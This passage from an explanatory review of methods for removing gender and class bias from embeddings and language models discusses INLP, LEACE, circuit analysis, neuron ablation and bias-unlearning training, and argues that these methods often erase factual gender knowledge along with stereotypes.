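But their tests can't show how much of what remains is stereotype. The most female words in their list include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones include "rookie" and "training camp". These words would cluster by subject even if nobody associated sport with men. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about "chemist", which may have many male-leaning neighbours simply because they are other scientific words. A method that broke up all these clusters would also remove much of what the vectors encode about sport and chemistry.

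### Erasing what a linear classifier can find

Ravfogel and colleagues' method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Elazar and colleagues also used for amnesic probing. Each round trains a new gender classifier and deletes the direction it relies on.

After 35 rounds of removing learned gender directions from GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling female-leaning from male-leaning words had dropped from 100 to 49.3 percent, and the words no longer clustered by gender. Removing directions learned from data worked better than removing directions built from pairs such as woman–man. With ten directions removed, the classifier's accuracy was 54.4 percent for learned directions and 80.7 percent for those built from pairs.

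A small neural network could still recover gender from the vectors with 85.0 percent accuracy. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure doesn't show that the gender information is gone.

INLP's thirty-five rounds may also be more than necessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed a single direction, the difference between the average female and average male vectors. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did and changed the other words' neighbours less.

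Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one direction can be enough. They proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all the groups have the same average vector. "Better" means a lower loss, for any loss function that is convex (bowl-shaped) in the classifier's output, as the usual ones are. Because the loss is convex and the classifier is linear, its average loss on a group is at least as high as its loss on the group's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, the classifier gives both averages the same score, so always guessing that score would do at least as well as the classifier.

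Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance they move. For two groups, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − k(x) δ, with k(x) = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

where δ is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together.

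This example represents each of four invented biographies as a vector. The first number is the biography's position on a gender line, and the second measures how formal the text is.

| | Original | First number set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman, formal | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| woman, informal | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| man, formal | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| man, informal | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

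The women average (2, 0) and the men (−2, 0), so δ is (4, 0). The covariance matrix has 5 and 1 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so k(x) is (x₁ − x₂)/4, which equals 0.5 for both women and −0.5 for both men. LEACE therefore subtracts 2 from the women's first number and adds 2 to the men's, and both groups then average (0, 0). Setting the first number to zero also gives both groups this average, but the mean squared change is 5 instead of 4. Zeroing also removes the link between formality and the first number, which LEACE preserves.

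### What erasure does not guarantee

Equal averages don't prevent a nonlinear classifier from recovering gender. Suppose the vectors for women are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the vectors for men are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, yet multiplying the two numbers in each vector gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

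*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't cover AUC either. If four women score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and four men all score 0, both groups average 0. But the woman scores higher in 12 of the 16 woman–man pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An auditor who uses AUC to check for gender information could therefore still find it after a perfect linear erasure.

Averages that match over a whole dataset may still differ within parts of it. Suppose one number averages 1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons. If all four groups are the same size, the number averages 0 for both women and men, but anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can use it to predict the person's gender.

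A test on a large set of web biographies suggests that this matters in practice. Researchers trained classifiers to predict a person's profession from BERT's vector for the biography, and measured the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised the right profession:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
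| LEACE | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

LEACE more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by 2 points. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the altered vectors, about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap disappeared. INLP's reduction had persisted after retraining, probably because Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on a single profession, which also removes differences within professions. However, INLP lowered accuracy more than LEACE did.

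For a language model, the most serious problem is that complete erasure removes the facts too. A transformer scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final vector h with an output vector for that word, so

log [P("she") / P("he")] = (u_she − u_he) · h

The log-odds of "she" over "he" are linear in the model's final vector, h. If someone erases gender from these vectors, using sentences about aunts and uncles as examples, the average h becomes the same for both groups, and so do the average log-odds. On average, the model would then prefer "she" no more strongly after sentences like "The aunt said that" than after ones like "The uncle said that". Exempting a list of words such as "aunt" can't solve this, because a transformer computes a new vector for each context. The nurse's gender is unspecified in "The nurse arrived" but specified in "My sister is a nurse".

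### Finding the parts of a network that carry gender

Another approach is to find the parts of a network that produce stereotypes and switch off only those. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) started this line of work on gender bias in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, using a method from medical statistics. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the drug affects health both directly and through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated individual neurons (the network's units) and attention heads (the parts that carry out attention) as intermediate steps, like the aspirin.

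After "The nurse said that", one example model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1, about 94 times as high. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, the researchers keep "nurse" in the sentence but replace the neuron's value with the one it has when the model reads "man". Relatively few components accounted for most of the effect, and larger models showed larger effects.

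However, the comparison cannot separate stereotypes from facts. "Man" is male by definition, so a neuron that the model needs to choose "he" after "man" will also appear biased.

Veloso and Schütze designed GKnow to separate gender stereotypes from facts about gender. Each prompt combines a subject that implies a gender, such as "the sister" or "the nurse", with a gendered word for the model to predict. Subjects and predictions each come in five types: pronouns, explicit words such as "female", names, nouns that are gendered by definition, and stereotyped jobs or traits. A prompt counts as stereotypical if its subject or the predicted word involves a stereotype. Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of the 91,490 prompts in the full set.

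For each type of prompt, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections in the network that reproduces at least 80 percent of the model's behaviour when everything outside it is disabled. Testing every connection separately would take too long, so they estimated its importance:

1. They paired each prompt with one of the same length about the opposite gender, such as "man" in place of "nurse".
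2. They multiplied the difference in activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the output, averaged over five steps between them. This estimates how much the output would change if that connection carried the other prompt's activation.
3. They kept the 10,000 connections with the highest scores, then 20,000, and so on until the behaviour returned.

They then ran each circuit on the other tasks. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, as the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduced:

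| Factual task | Its own circuit | Stereotype circuit on this task | This task's circuit on the stereotype task |
|---|---|---|---|
| pronoun after "the woman" | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| pronoun after "Mary" | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| pronoun after "the sister" | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| gender of "she" | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| gender of "Mary" | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| gender of "the sister" | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

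(On the stereotype tasks, the stereotype circuits themselves scored 0.89 for pronouns and 0.80 for gender.)

Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are severely entangled, but the table supports this less consistently than they suggest. The stereotype circuits performed the factual tasks about as well as the factual circuits did, but the factual circuits often did not match the stereotype circuits on the stereotype tasks. This may be because the stereotype circuits are larger and so contain more of the connections that any gender task needs. The results for "the sister" are better evidence of entanglement, because a circuit chosen only for a factual task reproduced 71 to 75 percent of the stereotyped behaviour.

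### Switching off "bias neurons"

Veloso and Schütze then tested ablation on Llama and on OLMo 7B. They ranked neurons by their contribution to stereotyped predictions and set the top 10 or 50 to zero. As well as GKnow, they used StereoSet and DiFair, a test by Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar that separates sentences with clues to a person's gender from sentences without any. For DiFair, the table gives the gap between the probabilities of male and female words, in percentage points. The other rows show how often the model preferred the expected or stereotyped answer:

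| | Llama, intact | 10 off | 50 off | OLMo, intact | 10 off | 50 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKnow, stereotypical | 78.75% | 77.50% | 52.50% | 77.50% | 65.00% | 66.25% |
| GKnow, factual | 100% | 98.90% | 89.56% | 98.90% | 97.25% | 93.41% |
| StereoSet | 65.38% | 65.38% | 60.58% | 68.27% | 67.31% | 62.50% |
| DiFair, no clues | 6.48 | 5.84 | 2.23 | 9.63 | 7.81 | 4.78 |
| DiFair, with clues | 45.57 | 40.31 | 15.30 | 48.26 | 39.17 | 26.74 |

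Switching off 50 neurons slightly improved both models' StereoSet scores, but Llama, which had answered all 182 factual prompts correctly, got 19 wrong after the ablation. StereoSet doesn't detect this kind of damage because it counts any shift from the stereotyped answer towards the opposite one as an improvement, whatever the reason. A model that could no longer distinguish women from men could score very well, because it would have no gender stereotypes left to express.

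The DiFair results are the clearest evidence that the ablation was not selective. In Llama, the gap shrank by about two-thirds both in sentences without clues to gender, where a smaller gap is desirable, and in sentences with clues, where a smaller gap is harmful. In OLMo, both gaps shrank by roughly half.

On GKnow's own prompts, the ablation looks somewhat better. Switching off 10 neurons in OLMo reduced the stereotyped answers from 62 to 52 out of 80 and the correct factual answers by only 3 out of 182. Switching off 40 more lost another 7 correct answers without reducing the stereotyped ones any further. A developer might accept the first trade-off, although switching off even 10 neurons narrowed the gap in DiFair's sentences with clues by almost a fifth.

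The researchers also tried switching off only neurons that ranked highly for stereotyped predictions but not for factual ones. Switching off 50 of these didn't change the preferred answer to any prompt, so the earlier reduction in stereotypes must have come from switching off neurons that ranked highly for both. Switching off random neurons had no significant effect either, which rules out general damage from losing any 50 neurons as the cause.

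Researchers often set a neuron to its average value instead of zero, but this did not reliably preserve the facts. With 50 neurons set to their averages, OLMo's score on factual prompts fell to 73.08 percent. Ablation can also affect grammar. After Veloso and Schütze set just 5 of OLMo's neurons to zero, the number of personal pronouns among its ten most likely next words fell from 308 to 130 across prompts that called for one, while verbs became more common.

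### Methods that try to keep the facts

These results are evidence against removing stereotypes by switching off neurons, but they don't show that stereotypes and facts are inseparable. Suppose a model stores factual gender along (1, 1) and a stereotype along (1, −1), where each number is the activation of one neuron. The two directions are perpendicular, so deleting one would leave the other intact. But each direction uses both neurons, so setting either neuron to zero damages both the fact and the stereotype. Similarly, two circuits can carry different information through the same connections.

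A method that works with directions could do better if researchers label facts and stereotypes separately. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes one candidate, SPLINCE, which provides the same protection against linear classifiers as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the vectors and a second label. Researchers could use it to erase information about which occupations are stereotypically female while preserving information about which nouns are female by definition.

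Veloso and Schütze cite work by Limisiewicz and Mareček that uses probes to remove the stereotypical gender signal from a model's representations while keeping the factual one. This can't work if the two signals correspond to the same direction, and it works poorly if their directions are close. A linear transformation that deletes one direction and leaves another unchanged has to stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. This minimum factor rises from 1 at 90 degrees to 5.8 at 10 degrees, and any noise along the stretched direction grows with it. The angle between factual and stereotypical gender in a given model therefore largely determines how cleanly a linear method can separate them.

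Further training can achieve much larger reductions in bias on the standard benchmarks. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to assign lower probability to StereoSet's stereotyped sentences and higher probability to the opposite sentences. A third training objective kept predictions on unrelated text close to those of the original models. If a bias reversed, they swapped the roles of the two sets of sentences.

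| Model | StereoSet before | StereoSet after | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.74 | 50.83 | −0.20 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.26 | 50.62 | −0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.19 | 49.92 | −1.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.69 | 51.71 | −0.40 |

StereoSet's ideal stereotype score is 50, and its language score measures how often a model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one. An earlier editing method, BiasEdit, had lowered Llama 3's language score by 26 points. The training sentences came from a different part of StereoSet than the test sentences. Llama 3's gender score also fell from 60.31 to 49.62 on CrowS-Pairs, which the researchers did not use for training.

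These are the best scores of any method discussed here, and the models hardly lost any general ability. But the training swaps its two sets whenever the score falls below 50, so it aims directly at that score, and neither benchmark was designed to check whether a model still treats uncles as men. The language score might not detect such a loss either, because a model can rank relevant words above irrelevant ones without using gender correctly. Running the trained models on GKnow's factual prompts and DiFair's sentences with clues would show whether they still use gender correctly. Zakizadeh and colleagues propose a single score for this purpose, which is higher when a model ignores gender where it is irrelevant and uses it where it is known.

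### Facts and stereotypes about class

None of these experiments tried to remove class associations, and it isn't obvious which facts about class they would have to keep. A version of GKnow for class could compare the probability of "poor" after "The pauper is" and after "The cleaner is", since only a pauper is poor by definition. But words like "pauper" are rare, and most of what a model can learn about class comes from cues that are only statistically related to it, such as jobs, surnames and hobbies.

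Whether a statement about class is a fact or a stereotype depends on how class is measured. "Cleaners are working class" is a fact if class means occupation, but a generalisation with many exceptions if class means wealth.

Deleting class information would also remove more useful knowledge, because class is closely tied to other facts a model needs. Ravfogel and colleagues classified tweets as happy or sad after removing linear information about whether the writer used African-American English. When the dialect was equally common in happy and sad tweets, the removal lowered accuracy by 1 point. When 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones were in the dialect, accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent. Part of the original 84 percent must have come from using the dialect as a shortcut, but the removal also took away information about sentiment. Income and occupation are also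 strongly related, so although LEACE can handle a continuous attribute such as income, erasing income from biographies would also erase much of what distinguishes a surgeon's biography from a cleaner's.

Removing all information about class from a model would often be harmful. A user who says that the rent is overdue needs different financial advice from one who has just inherited a house. A more sensible aim is to keep what users say about their circumstances and remove what the model infers from their surname or taste in sport. Researchers could test a method for doing this on two sets of conversations, one in which users state their financial situation and one in which they only mention a hobby. A successful method would leave the model's advice unchanged in the first set and make it independent of the hobby in the second.
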